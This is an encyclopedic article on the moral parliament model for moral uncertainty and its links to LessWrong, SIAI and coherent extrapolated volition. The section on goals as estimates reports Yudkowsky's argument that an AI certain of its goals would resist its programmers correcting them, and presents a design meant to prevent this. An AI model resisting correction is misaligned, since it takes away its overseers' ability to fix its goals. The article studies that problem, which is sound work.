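# The moral parliament on LessWrong and at the Singularity Institute: moral uncertainty and the goals of a Friendly AI

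## Moral uncertainty, Friendly AI and the two groups that discussed them

The moral parliament, or parliamentary model, is a proposal for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it on a blog on 1 January 2009 and described it as joint work with his colleague Toby Ord. To use it, a person imagines a parliament of delegates sent by each moral theory, with more delegates for more probable theories, and then does what the delegates would decide. Bostrom's post does not mention artificial intelligence, but over the following years writers on the discussion site LessWrong and at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) took up the idea when discussing what goals to give a machine much more intelligent than its makers.

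One question is how a person should act when they don't know which moral theory is true. Another is what goals a superintelligent AI should have. Either question can arise without the other, but they are easy to confuse because an answer to either has to deal with conflicting values. If everyone on Earth were certain of their own ethics and they all disagreed, nobody would face the first question, but the AI's builders would still face the second. And someone unsure whether it is wrong to eat meat faces the first question whether or not anyone ever builds such an AI.

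### Deciding when the facts are uncertain

Discussions of moral uncertainty usually start from the theory of choice under uncertainty about facts. A person's credence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to it. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

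Take someone deciding whether to carry a raincoat, with a credence of 30% that it will rain. The utilities here are invented.

| Action | Rain (30%) | Dry (70%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coat | 6 | 8 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 |
| Leave the coat | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

She should take the coat. If her credence in rain were below 25%, she should leave it at home.

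The size of the numbers has no meaning by itself. If she multiplied every utility in the table by ten, or added fifty to each, the coat would still be the better choice at exactly the same credences. The utility functions *U* and *kU + c* describe the same preferences for any positive number *k* and any number *c*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The choice of scale doesn't matter when there is only one set of preferences.

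### Deciding when morality is uncertain

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which fundamental moral theory is correct, as opposed to not knowing the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows everything relevant about what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

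Catholic theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries argued over something close to the problem of moral uncertainty. Modern philosophers had written little about it even by 2020, when MacAskill and colleagues could find only one book and fewer than twenty published articles that treated it at length. So when Bostrom wrote about the subject in 2009, it had no settled method.

An obvious method is to treat moral theories like the weather, multiplying the utilities each theory assigns by one's credence in it and adding the results. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, explained why this does not work as it stands, using two very similar theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. An act could add 5 units to total happiness and lower average happiness by 2, for example by creating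 a person who is happy, but less happy than those already alive. If four people have 15 units each, adding a fifth with 5 units raises the total from 60 to 65 and lowers the average from 15 to 13. Should someone with a credence of *X* per cent in the total view, and the rest in the average view, perform the act?

Bostrom left the question open, and simple arithmetic shows why it is difficult. If the gain of 5 is weighed directly against the loss of 2, the act is worth doing whenever the credence in total utilitarianism is above 2/7, or about 29%. But this assumes, without justification, that one unit of average happiness matters as much on the average view as one unit of total happiness does on the total view. The average fell for a population of five, so one could as reasonably count the loss once for each person, as 10 instead of 2, which raises the required credence to two thirds. If the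 loss is counted as 20, the required credence is 80%. A person with a credence of one half should go ahead under the first count and refrain under the other two.

Sharing happiness as a unit doesn't make the two theories comparable, because the comparison is of moral importance, and neither theory specifies how important its own concerns are by the other's standards. Multiplying all of average utilitarianism's utilities by five changes none of its recommendations. This freedom to rescale utilities did no harm in the raincoat example, but here the decision depends on which scale is used.

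Philosophers call the missing step an intertheoretic comparison, which compares how much is at stake in a choice according to two moral theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, report that no method of making such comparisons is widely accepted, and that philosophers still dispute whether they are possible even in principle. One response is normalisation, a rule that puts the utility functions of different theories on one scale so that they can be added. Such a rule might treat the best options of every theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad, but any normalisation rule needs its own defence.

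Two utilitarian theories are easier to compare than theories of different kinds. Bostrom's first, more general objection was that many moral theories include the claim that one should not always maximise expected utility. A deontological theory, for example, judges acts by duties and prohibitions. If it forbids eating pork absolutely, it is unclear what number should represent the wrongness of eating a pork pie, to be weighed against a utilitarian's estimate of the pleasure of eating it and the suffering of the pig. Some theories may only rank options, with no measure of how much better one is than another. Bostrom also listed contractarian theories, virtue ethics, and theories about the nature of morality itself, such as error theory, the view that all moral claims are false.

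Instead of adding, one might follow the theory that seems most likely to be true. Newberry and Ord discuss this rule under the name "My Favourite Theory". It has the advantage of needing no comparison between theories, but its result depends on how one counts them. They describe someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is correct and gives the other 10% to egoism, the theory that one should pursue one's own interest. If she divides her utilitarianism equally among ten slightly different versions, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite. She may then have to do something that she is 90% sure is wrong. The rule also ignores stakes. A theory with a credence of 51% would always override one with 49%, even where the choice is trivial according to the first and a matter of life and death according to the second.

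Even if someone could compare stakes across moral theories, weighing those stakes would raise another problem. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Almost nobody believes this, but if a driver gives the theory a credence of one in a thousand and kills ten thousand insects in a year, a straightforward calculation makes that year of driving morally equivalent to ten human deaths. Philosophers call it fanaticism when an improbable theory with enormous stakes dominates a decision. Bostrom and Ord wanted a procedure that would let a less probable theory prevail on the matters most important by its standards, without letting either that theory or the most probable one decide everything.

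### The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute

Bostrom and Ord belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford. Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, according to the institute's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In its early period it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of its work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Ord was a research associate who worked on decision-making and ethics, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

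Members of FHI had discussed the dangers of AI for years, but according to Sandberg, the institute began to treat AI as a main subject of research in about 2010 and 2011. He discusses the parliamentary model in his chapter on ethics, as an answer to moral disagreement and to a person's own doubts about which moral framework is correct. Like the text of the post, this evidence from FHI indicates that the model began as moral philosophy and was later applied to machines.

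SIAI had started from AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its founding to July 2000. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its central subject was Friendly AI, the institute's term for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky expected that a sufficiently capable AI could redesign itself to become even more capable, which he and others called recursive self-improvement, and that its makers might then be unable to correct it. On that view, the AI's initial goals matter a great deal, and someone has to define "good for humanity" in terms a machine could act on. Yudkowsky's answer, proposed in 2004, was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

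The moral philosophers and the AI theorists had separately reached a problem about conflicting values, and they knew one another. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. He and Bostrom later wrote a handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011, in draft), which discusses, among other things, how to ensure that thinking machines do not harm people. A blog connected the two groups from day to day.

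### A shared blog

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog about systematic errors in human thinking and how to avoid them. The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of FHI, hosted it. The introductory notice said that FHI had brought readers the forum, and that the opinions in it were those of individuals and not endorsed by FHI or the university. Sandberg counts the start of the blog among FHI's early outreach. The blog's later *About* page mentions affiliations with several organisations and states that none of them had paid the bloggers to write.

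A few dozen people, including Bostrom, wrote for the blog, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Readers could see the overlap between Oxford and SIAI. In October 2008 one of them, nameandnature (2008), recommended the blog to friends as that of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and named Yudkowsky as one of its main contributors.

Bostrom posted the parliamentary model there ten weeks later. He closed by asking for better ideas or improvements to the model from an audience that had been reading Yudkowsky on rationality and AI for two years. A saved copy of the page shows 71 comments, but not all are from 2009. At least one refers to a book that Bostrom published in 2014. People around SIAI could read the proposal on the site but not in a philosophy journal, since Newberry and Ord write that nobody had set the idea down formally before their own 2021 report. They trace it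 to a suggestion Bostrom made in 2006.

LessWrong did not yet exist when Bostrom's post appeared. Someone had registered its web address on 10 December 2008, and a test version went live on 26 February 2009, eight weeks after the post. On 5 March, as Overcoming Bias (2009) announced, the site opened to posts from any reader whose comments had earned at least twenty favourable votes. Yudkowsky's old posts were its first material. Its founders set it up as a sister site to Overcoming Bias, and it carried the same kind of notice, naming FHI as sponsor and stating that the institute did not necessarily endorse its content. By the end of 2011 the site described itself as associated with both FHI and the Singularity Institute, in a passage that *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011) reproduced.

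Anyone could post on LessWrong, and researchers at FHI and SIAI argued there alongside students, programmers and people writing under pseudonyms. A post or comment on the site is evidence of what its author thought on that date, not of either institute's position, even when the author worked for one of them.

### The main episodes

- **2004:** Yudkowsky proposes coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a Friendly AI.
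- **2009:** Bostrom publishes the parliamentary model on Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong opens.
- **2010:** Writers on LessWrong compare bargaining with expected utility for someone unsure of their own values.
- **2012:** The parliament reappears with idealised versions of a single person as its members.
- **2014:** Contributors to LessWrong try to turn the metaphor into exact rules.
- **2021:** Newberry and Ord publish a formal account of the model as an FHI technical report.
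- **2024:** FHI closes in April, and its final report includes the parliamentary model in its survey of the institute's work.

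## How Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament works

Bostrom described the parliamentary model in a single paragraph of his post. Someone who wants to use it goes through five steps.

1. She lists moral theories that exclude one another and gives each a credence.
2. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of 100, a theory with a credence of 30% has 30 delegates.
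3. The delegates bargain with one another for support on the issues before them.
4. They vote.
5. She does what the parliament has decided.

None of these steps requires comparing the stakes of one theory with those of another. The number of delegates a theory gets depends only on the credence assigned to it, and each delegate only needs to know which outcomes are better according to her own theory, and by how much. Rescaling her utilities would not change how she bargains or votes, so the parliament avoids the difficulty of adding total utilitarianism's utilities to those of average utilitarianism.

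### The lottery assumption

In an ordinary parliament, a party with 51 of the 100 seats can pass whatever it likes without bargaining, because it doesn't need the other 49 members' votes. A moral parliament that worked this way would let any theory with a credence above 50% decide everything, however much was at stake according to the other theories.

Bostrom and Ord removed this threshold with what Bostrom called an extra trick. The delegates act as if each option's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so they treat an option with 30 votes out of 100 as having a 30% chance. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

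The delegates bargain differently because they falsely believe that a lottery decides the outcome. Under majority rule, only the vote that tips the balance matters, but in a lottery each of the 100 votes adds one percentage point to an option's chance of winning. A bloc of 51 expects to lose 49% of the time, so it will make concessions to gain more votes. Newberry and Ord add that the bloc has a reason to look for compromises. If a minority is about to vote for something the majority detests, both sides may do better by agreeing on an option that each likes nearly as much as its favourite.

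One could actually hold the lottery. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "sortition model" in which someone with a credence of 20% in Kantianism follows it in 20% of cases. The drawback is that she will sometimes do something she is almost certain is wrong. Bostrom and Ord wanted the bargaining that a lottery encourages without this drawback. Members of a real parliament would soon notice that no lottery was held, as Newberry and Ord remark, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

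### Ninety per cent egoism

Bostrom gave the example of a person with 90% credence in moral egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. He expected her parliament to have her act selfishly most of the time, with some concessions on matters that are especially important by utilitarian standards. She might give part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and otherwise act in her own interest.

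He gave no figures, but a simple case shows how ten delegates could get that far against ninety. Suppose the parliament has ten decisions to make. Nine are everyday choices between a selfish and a selfless option, and winning one is worth 1 unit to either side. The tenth is whether to make the donation, which is worth 100 units to the utilitarians and minus half a unit to the egoists. If all the delegates vote for their own side, the egoists have a 90% chance of winning each vote, so they expect 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 units. The utilitarians expect 0.1 × 109 = 10.9 units.

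The utilitarians offer to vote selfishly on all nine everyday matters if the egoists support the donation. The egoists would get 9 units for certain, a little more than before, and the utilitarians would get 100. The egoists accept, and all ten votes are unanimous. Without the lottery assumption, the egoists would have won every vote by 90 to 10 and blocked the donation.

Bostrom also liked that the model leaves room for unconventional projects that might do a great deal of good, as long as they don't interfere too much with what other major theories treat as central.

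### A trade across two issues

Two issues are enough for a trade. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, imagines someone torn between utilitarianism and a common-sense morality on which killing is much worse than letting die. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to the local needy or to the reduction of existential risk. Greaves gives the two theories equal credence. To see what a minority can do, suppose instead that common-sense morality has 60 delegates and utilitarianism 40. Greaves's utilities, restated as what each side gains by getting its way, are these:

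| Issue | Utilitarians (40) want | Worth to them | Common-sense delegates (60) want | Worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing or letting die | Kill one | 1 | Let two die | 19 |
| Donation | Existential risk | 19 | Local needy | 1 |

If nobody trades, the utilitarians expect 0.4 × 20 = 8 units and the common-sense delegates 0.6 × 20 = 12. If each side gives way on the issue that matters less to it, both get 19. The parliament then lets the two die and gives the money to reducing existential risk, so the utilitarians get their way on the issue they care about most, despite being the minority.

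The majority agrees to this only because it believes the lottery is real. If it knew the real rule, it would refuse, win both votes by 60 to 40, and get 20 units instead of 19. The false belief can protect even a small minority. If the common-sense view has a credence of *c*, its delegates expect 20*c* units without a trade, which is less than 19 as long as *c* is below 95%.

The example also shows how much the outcome depends on details that Bostrom left open. The two sides needn't exchange all their votes. Suppose the utilitarians trade their 40 votes on killing for some of the majority's 60 votes on the donation. The 40 votes are worth 0.4 units to them, and each vote on the donation is worth 0.19, so even three votes would leave them better off by their own reckoning. The majority would be willing to give all 60. But the utilitarians need 11 to win the real count. If they settle for nine,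 they believe they have raised the chance of their donation from 40% to 49%, but they lose by 51 to 49. The five steps don't determine where between three and 60 the bargain falls. For this reason, Greaves calls the model underspecified and asks what the bargaining and voting procedures are. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, later answered with a formula from bargaining theory.

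### What Bostrom and Ord disclaimed

Bostrom introduced the moral parliament as "a kind of metaphor" and said that he and Ord did not think it was literally and exactly correct. He also called it "a bit under-determined", though he thought it got things roughly right.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, reproduces a later comment in which Bostrom was more specific. He wrote that one reason he had called the model imprecise was that voting systems have known defects. But he thought people understand real parliaments well enough to draw some conclusions from the comparison, for example that a view with more delegates will usually have more influence. He and Ord wanted to remove certain features of real parliaments by stipulation. Their stipulations included the lottery assumption and a ban on blackmail between delegates, though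 they had no full definition of what the ban ruled out. They also had not defined a rule for setting the agenda. Bostrom concluded that the model was "far from a complete formal model".

The lottery assumption makes the ban on blackmail more important. Suppose ten delegates threaten to vote for something that the other 90 find horrifying unless they get their way on an unrelated issue. Under majority rule the 90 could ignore them. If the 90 believe a lottery will decide the vote, they see a 10% chance of disaster and may well give in. A definition of blackmail also has to exclude ordinary trades, in which a delegate offers to vote against her own convictions as a favour rather than a punishment. Eliezer Yudkowsky also raised the problem of threats, in a comment that the 2014 post reproduces.

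Bostrom still recommended the general idea in July 2014. In a talk at All Souls College, Oxford, published as *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he called something like the parliamentary model a fairly robust way to take moral uncertainty into account.

### Infinite penalties and Neurath's ship

Several readers of the 2009 post doubted that a new method was needed. One argued that a utility function can represent any moral system a computer could follow, including Kantianism, the ethics of duty derived from Immanuel Kant. If so, an expected-utility calculation can include Kantianism along with other moral systems.

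"It's not so easy," Bostrom told a commenter called Tim. Suppose one represents an absolute prohibition on lying by giving every lie a utility of minus infinity. Someone with a credence of only 0.01% in Kantianism is considering a lie that would do 100 units of good by utilitarian standards. The expected utility of lying is

0.9999 × 100 + 0.0001 × (−∞) = −∞.

She must not lie, even though she is almost certain that some form of utilitarianism is correct. The result is the same for any finite benefit and any credence above zero. Bostrom mentioned the surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, but they don't help here, because a ten-thousandth of an infinite quantity is still infinite.

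A large finite penalty would avoid this, but someone has to choose its size, and Kantianism gives no basis for choosing it. In this example, she should lie if the penalty is below about a million units and refrain if it is above that.

Bostrom also doubted that a utility function of this kind would capture the structure of Kantianism. A contributor to the 2014 discussion gave an example that supports his doubt. A strict deontologist won't tell one lie even to avoid having to tell ten later. If lies were merely very bad outcomes, she should tell the one to avoid the ten.

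In the parliamentary model, a theory with a credence of 0.01% gets one delegate in a parliament of 10,000. Even if she considers lying infinitely bad, the most she can offer in exchange for support against it is her vote on every other issue. According to Newberry and Ord, a theory cannot gain influence overall by treating more situations as high-stakes. The model addresses fanaticism in this way, but it doesn't settle how a delegate with an absolute prohibition should bargain, since she may accept no trade that involves any lying.

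Bostrom's other long reply was to Robin Hanson, who preferred to stay with expected utility. If people can be unsure which moral theory is correct, they can also be unsure which decision theory is correct, and whether the parliamentary model is the right response to either doubt. Bostrom agreed that one can always move up a level like this. He suspected that for uncertainty about decision theory in general we are "onboard Neurath's ship". The philosopher Otto Neurath had compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

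Bostrom therefore proposed to start with the more limited problem of moral uncertainty. If the framework worked there, one might extend it to uncertainty about metaethics, or to conflicts between morality and self-interest. He acknowledged that some higher-level disagreements might themselves be moral. He and Ord didn't yet know whether their framework was a kind of metaethical theory or belonged entirely to the non-moral part of rationality. This explains why someone might start using the model before answering every question about it, but it gives no reason to prefer the parliament to another starting point, such as Hanson's.

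### When near-allies split the vote

The most damaging objection in the comments concerns the lottery assumption. A reader called Harras pointed out that delegates who misunderstand the voting rule can fail to prevent a result that nearly all of them consider terrible. Suppose five theories have a credence of 16% each, and each ranks a different one of the options A1 to A5 first. All five theories rate these options almost equally, but they rate a further option, X, as terrible. A sixth theory, with a credence of 20%, ranks X first.

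| Option | Votes | Chance the delegates believe in | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 | 16 each | 16% each | All lose |
| X | 20 | 20% | Wins |

The 80 delegates who oppose X could defeat it by uniting behind A1. But they believe X has a 20% chance whether they unite or not, so they have no reason to abandon their favourites. Under the pretended lottery, the person therefore always does X, even though she is 80% sure it is terrible. A real lottery would have chosen X only one time in five.

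Telling the delegates the true rule would solve the problem because they would then unite. But any group with more than half the votes would also realise that it could ignore everybody else, so the 50% threshold would return. Harras described this as a dilemma about what the delegates should know.

The objection also limits an advantage that Newberry and Ord claim for the model over My Favourite Theory. In their example, egoism has ten delegates and ten versions of utilitarianism share 90. They argue that the utilitarian delegates would have the same power however one divided them into theories, but this assumes that all the versions agree on the choice at hand. If each version recommends a slightly different charity, the utilitarian vote splits into ten groups of nine, and the ten egoists win. Newberry and Ord's 2021 version has the same weakness, because its delegates still suppose that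 a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes wins.

Bargaining can sometimes prevent this. The 80 delegates have a strong motive to offer the other 20 something in return for their votes, and if the 20 want support on other issues, the two sides may reach a deal. The objection is therefore strongest when the parliament has only one decision to make, or when X matters more to its supporters than anything they could get in exchange.

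One reply in the 2014 discussion was that the trouble arises only when a vote has more than two options. In a vote between only X and A1, X loses 80 to 20.

A vote on a single pair of options, however, leaves the delegates no third option on which to compromise. Greaves finds that her version of the model cannot take account of different stakes when there are only two options. Pairwise votes can also go round in a circle, as Newberry and Ord show with three equally probable theories:

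| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

If two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the parliament first compares A with B and then puts the winner against C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with C and A, it chooses B. Bostrom had no rule for the order. Newberry and Ord regard this circularity as a major theoretical defect. They add that a parliament that takes narrow decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have made. Its delegates have no way to concede a minor point now in return for a major one later.

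The same reply suggested approval voting, in which a delegate may vote for as many options as she likes. If the 80 delegates approve all of A1 to A5, each gets 80 approvals and X gets 20.

Whether they would do so depends on how the lottery assumption applies to the new ballots. If a delegate's approvals count as fractions of one vote, X still appears to have a 20% chance however many options the others approve. A supporter of A1 then does best to approve A1 alone, a tactic that Wikipedia's *Approval voting* calls bullet voting. If all the delegates do this, X wins again. If every approval counts as a full vote, the 80 delegates have a good reason to approve all five options, because this cuts the apparent chance of X to 20 in 420, or about 5%. But a theory's influence then depends on how many similar options are on the ballot. The supporters of X could get their 20% back by proposing four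 more options almost identical to it.

If delegates simply approve whatever their theories permit, without tactics or deals, the result is a rule that Newberry and Ord call "My Favourite Option", which picks the option most likely to be permissible. They apply it to Kira, who is choosing her dinner:

| | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates count too (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Pork is forbidden (20%) | Total approval |
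|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

The clams win, but Newberry and Ord think that with bargaining the parliament would more plausibly choose the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, while some have grave objections to each of the other dishes, a difference that simple approval doesn't capture.

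Another contributor suggested in 2014 that the delegates eliminate one option per round. They would forget each round before the next, so that every vote seemed like the only one on that issue. As A1 to A5 dropped out, their supporters would move to those that remained, and the last of the five would beat X by 80 to 20. The rules also prevented delegates from introducing new options, which Newberry and Ord expect to be one way for them to find a compromise. The contributor admitted that the scheme might have its own disadvantages.

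A commenter on Bostrom's post had assumed that delegates would vote on complete policies, including policies that involve chance. The 80 opponents of X could then all vote for a policy of choosing among A1 to A5 at random, with a probability of one fifth for each. Each of these options would still appear to have a 16% chance, and X a 20% chance, so none of the opponents would gain or lose by doing this. They would need some further reason to unite, such as a rule that indifferent delegates should join the largest group.

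The commenter conceded that voting on everything is less efficient. Newberry and Ord consider the extreme case, in which the parliament meets once and votes on every choice the person might ever face. This would get rid of the circular preferences and the self-defeating series of choices, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. They recommend using common sense to identify decisions where the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options fairly well defined, and convening the parliament for those.

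## Uncertainty and disagreement in coherent extrapolated volition

Bostrom and Ord's parliament is for one person with moral doubts, whereas coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is for an AI that serves all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted such an AI to follow the wishes that people would share if they knew more and thought better, rather than their present wishes or its programmers' moral opinions.

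Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred's decision is to take box A, there is a sense in which he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want with better knowledge, reasoning and self-understanding. In the box example, this only requires correcting one fact. It is much harder to work out what Fred would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like, particularly as he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask.

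### Whose wishes, and with what improvements

The AI would start by extrapolating the volitions of everyone alive at the time, and its programmers would count no more than anyone else. Chimpanzees would have no vote, though the extrapolated majority could give them one. Yudkowsky considered extrapolating each person separately and giving each their own wish. He rejected this as a starting point because separate volitions could never rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. A collective volition could still choose to hand power to individuals.

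He said, in what he called poetic terms, that the AI should look for what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's about the diamond. Thinking faster, which he took to include thinking better, leads people to plans they would have preferred after another week's thought.

The third improvement concerns desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

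Growing up together matters because people form their views among other people, so the AI should model how they would influence one another rather than what each would come to think alone.

People's extrapolated wishes would also determine how the extrapolation works, including which of their desires it considers and whether another procedure should replace it. Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would want.

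### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defined three quantities for describing how an extrapolation can go wrong or become hard to trust, and warned that they were ad hoc.

Spread is the range of different answers that extrapolating the same people could give. If you will certainly want a banana tomorrow, your volition has no spread on that point, but it has some if the chance is 30%. The chance may depend on quantum events that are random in principle, on facts the AI doesn't know, or on a calculation too long to carry out.

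Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one, but complain indignantly if you didn't. Even if the AI predicted both reactions perfectly, it could not satisfy you.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero. His wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as someone explained it. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and Yudkowsky put Fred's rejection of the murder in this group. A long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to the present person.

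A wish can be perfectly predictable or depend on chance, whether its distance is long or short. The wish to be a better person can widen or narrow the spread. For example, someone undecided about what kind of person to become may be unpredictable in thousands of later choices, but someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

### What the AI does with agreement and conflict

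Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread on the point in question and no strong disagreement. Coherence increases as more people agree, as their feelings become stronger, or as their philosophy becomes more settled, and it decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%.

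The AI would use its power only for goals on which there was coherence. It would need wide agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures, but less to keep humanity out of one, and the warning against those futures could come from more distant future selves. Spread, muddle and distance would all weaken the case for doing something faster than the case for preventing something.

In his example, there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

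Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If spread and muddle are too great for the AI to extrapolate at all, it must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down.

### Goals as estimates, 2001 to 2008

SIAI had an approach to uncertainty about an AI's goals more than seven years before Bostrom's post. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that an AI certain of its goals would have a reason to resist correction. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete the third. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two. Judged by its present goals, that future is worse, so it will try to stop them.

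He wanted the AI to regard Friendliness as something outside itself, which its current goals describe imperfectly, and to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about it. He called this design external reference semantics. In one example, the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to object to nine in ten unFriendly actions, but to only one in ten thousand Friendly ones. In 100,000 possible cases, they would object 9,000 times when the action was unFriendly and 9 times when it was Friendly. An objection therefore raises the probability that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%.

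Doubt about goals also affects the AI's plans. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly. An AI that reasons this way has a motive to keep learning from its programmers.

But the 81% is the chance of meeting a single standard. It doesn't help the AI judge a plan that is slightly good according to one candidate description of Friendliness and terrible according to another. In the simplest version of Yudkowsky's design, each goal's probability determined how desirable the steps towards it were. Weighting goals by probability requires a common scale for what is at stake, the difficulty that Bostrom and Ord later tried to avoid.

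In 2001 he also left open what Friendliness ultimately is. He gave a nonzero probability to objective morality, meaning moral propositions that could be proved without assuming any others. If there is no such morality, he would ground Friendliness in what humans have in common. When all humanity's desires are added up, selfish desires mostly cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic desires reinforce one another like the light waves in a laser. If 95% of people thought an equal division fair and each of the other 5% thought it fairer to own the whole solar system, the majority would decide. This passage already contained much of CEV, and the laser comparison reappears in the 2004 document.

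Yudkowsky discussed the meaning of moral words in a series of Overcoming Bias posts that LessWrong's *Metaethics* dates to between June and August 2008. In *The Meaning of Right*, the culmination of the series, Yudkowsky (2008) approached the word "should" by considering how a certain cognitive algorithm feels from the inside. Elsewhere in the series he argued that nobody can ask which criterion they should use without already relying on one. But people's standards include standards for changing their minds, so it makes sense to speak of what someone would consider right if she could think of every possible argument. On this view, a person who makes a moral mistake is wrong about what her own standards imply.

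Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* states the view more exactly. LessWrong has a copy, edited by Yudkowsky and others and last updated in August 2023. According to the article, a person who asks what is right is asking what she would want if she had complete information, had weighed every argument, and understood and controlled herself perfectly. Changing her brain would not change the answer. If a drug made her want to commit murder, murder would not become right, because "right" in her question refers to the standards she had when she asked it.

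### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" can mean three different things here. Suppose an AI could settle a distant region of space with a trillion people whose lives would be barely worth living. Total utilitarianism favours this, because a little happiness for each of a trillion people adds up to a great deal. Average utilitarianism opposes it if existing people are happier than the settlers would be.

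Ines is morally uncertain, with 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in average utilitarianism. If moral truth doesn't depend on what she thinks, she could know everything about the settlement and her own psychology and still not know whether the AI should go ahead.

Now suppose Ines is sure that total utilitarianism is correct. The AI extrapolates her volition and finds that her thinking could develop in many ways, depending on which arguments she meets first. In 60% of them she still favours the settlement, and in the other 40% she comes to oppose it. Her extrapolated volition shows spread, even though she feels certain today.

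Finally, suppose that the AI can predict everyone's extrapolated wishes exactly. It finds that 60% of people would favour the settlement and 40% would oppose it, and that none of them would ever change their minds. Neither the AI nor the people are uncertain about anything, but the AI still has to deal with a disagreement.

| | What the 60% measures | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral uncertainty | Ines's credence in a theory | Better moral arguments |
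| Spread | The chance that her thinking leads one way | Waiting to see which way she goes |
| Disagreement | The share of people on one side | A compromise or a decision rule |

A single prediction can involve both uncertainty and disagreement. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people, perfectly extrapolated, would agree with some proposition. The 99% is the AI's confidence in its extrapolation, and the range of 78% to 82% is the share of people who would agree.

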